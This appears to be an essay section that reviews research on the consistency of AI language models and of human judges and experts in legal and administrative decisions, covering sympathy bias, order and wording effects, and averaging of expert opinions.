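Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. It was an appeal against a war crimes conviction, based on a real one. The earlier researchers had varied whether the defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. They had also varied whether the precedent in the file favoured upholding or reversing the conviction.

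The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent did not significantly affect their decisions. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times, and its decisions varied with the precedent but not with the defendant's character. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

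This is evidence that GPT-4o ignored something that swayed the judges and that the law normally treats as irrelevant. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was less noisy, because a preference that moves judges in the same direction is a shared bias rather than noise. GPT-4o was quite noisy on part of the test. The published figures imply that when the precedent favoured reversal, it still upheld the conviction in about 76% of its runs, so two runs on the same papers would have ended differently about 36% of the time. Some of this noise was deliberate, since Posner and Saran chose a setting that allows some randomness, to imitate the natural variation in judges' decisions.

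Language models were not consistently indifferent to sympathy either. Posner and Saran ran eight set-ups of newer models that could read the full case file. Three showed a sympathy effect, and a fourth was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathy cues because it had read only summaries of the longest documents, but the cues were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it had received in full. When they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the defendant's character affected its answers.

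Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o is the better judge. Law students behaved much like it in the same experiment, and few people would say that students make better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because students could be better at applying precedent and worse at everything else a judge does. Their other argument is harder to answer. Judges sometimes depart from the rules to avoid an unjust or absurd result, and whether that is a fault depends on one's view of a judge's role.

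In the second experiment in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two states' laws applied to a car accident, a question 61 federal judges had already answered. In some versions, the court had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, it had to follow a looser standard and choose the state most closely connected to the dispute, which under precedent is the one where both people lived. GPT-5 always gave the answer the experiment counted as correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from chance.

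Judges may legitimately read a loose standard differently, as Posner and Saran note, but they have less excuse to differ when the rule is fixed. The fixed-rule comparison is better evidence for AI than the war crimes case because the correct answers came from the law, not from other judges' opinions. But it concerns a question the law nearly settles, whereas much of an asylum judge's work is deciding whether to believe someone, which no rule settles.

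### AI deciders are inconsistent too

Sibony's claim that a machine will keep making the same judgments as long as its algorithm doesn't change is true of a fixed formula like the bail model, but not of most language models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 appeals on which real judges had split and asked each model 20 times who should win, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found none of the reasoning unsound. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument, much as two judges' opinions might.

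Those models are now old, but newer ones have related problems. Suttle and Lillis (2026, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*) tested 20 model set-ups as judges in 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, three of them also judges, acted as advocates, and each argued both sides of every case. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% of trials before the least persuadable judge and in over 90% before the most persuadable.

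Not all of this is a fault, since a good judge should respond to a good argument. But the order in which the judge reads the two sides should make no difference. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in trials between the strongest and weakest advocates and counted how often the winner changed. They also had the models decide each case repeatedly without any arguments.

| Model acting as judge | Winner changed when the order changed | Gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments |
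|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (larger reasoning budget) | 11% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger reasoning budget) | 18% | 97% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 71% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 72% |

GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting was no more consistent than a coin flip. It had seemed one of the hardest models to persuade only because it couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. When given only one side's argument, it changed its answer 82% of the time.

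A model's answers can also depend on wording. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that models' answers about 138 insurance scenarios were unstable when researchers varied the form of the question. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested whether models that grade text change their verdicts after small surface edits, such as adding the filler words people use on social media. One Llama model changed its verdict 12% of the time, and a GPT model about 2%. Newer and larger models tended to be steadier.

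These results matter because no two people send in identical files. To treat like cases alike, an AI has to give the same answer to two applicants with equally strong claims, even if one writes clumsily or has a worse lawyer. Running the same file twice doesn't test that. But agencies can test an AI in ways they can't easily test a judge, who would remember the case. They can give the AI every file in both orders and several wordings, and refer any file that gets different answers to a person.

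### Making people more consistent

Agencies can also reduce noise among the experts they already have by averaging independent opinions, as in the underwriting example. According to research that Hai-Jew describes, a second guess from the same person gives about a tenth of the benefit of another person's opinion, though waiting before asking again increases the gain. Sibony also recommends comparisons over absolute ratings, because people agree more about which of two employees is better than about whether one of them is a "four". Splitting one broad rating into several narrower ones, however, did little to reduce noise among the Norwegian child welfare workers.

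Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested comparisons in an experiment with 643 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates. One group reviewed their estimates one at a time, and another did the same but also saw an algorithm's price estimates. Others reviewed pairs of apartments that they had ranked in the opposite order from most people, and the researchers told some of these participants about the mismatch.

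People who saw the algorithm's estimates or reviewed the mismatched pairs changed their answers more often than those who reviewed them one at a time. Their final estimates were closer to the real prices and to one another's. The algorithm's estimates had the larger effect, and telling people about the mismatch made no significant difference. Reviewing pairs doesn't require anyone to know the right prices, so an agency could use it for decisions that nobody can check. But it pulls people towards the majority, which helped here because the majority was a good guide to prices. The participants were not professional appraisers, who might be less willing to change their minds.

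Advice from an AI can make one expert much better and a large panel worse. Suppose each underwriter in the earlier example sees the AI's quote and moves halfway towards it. A single underwriter's error falls from 100 to 42, which is better than the AI's 68. The error of four underwriters' average quote falls only from 25 to about 23. For eight, it rises from 12.5 to about 20, because they all share half of the AI's bias, which averaging can't remove.
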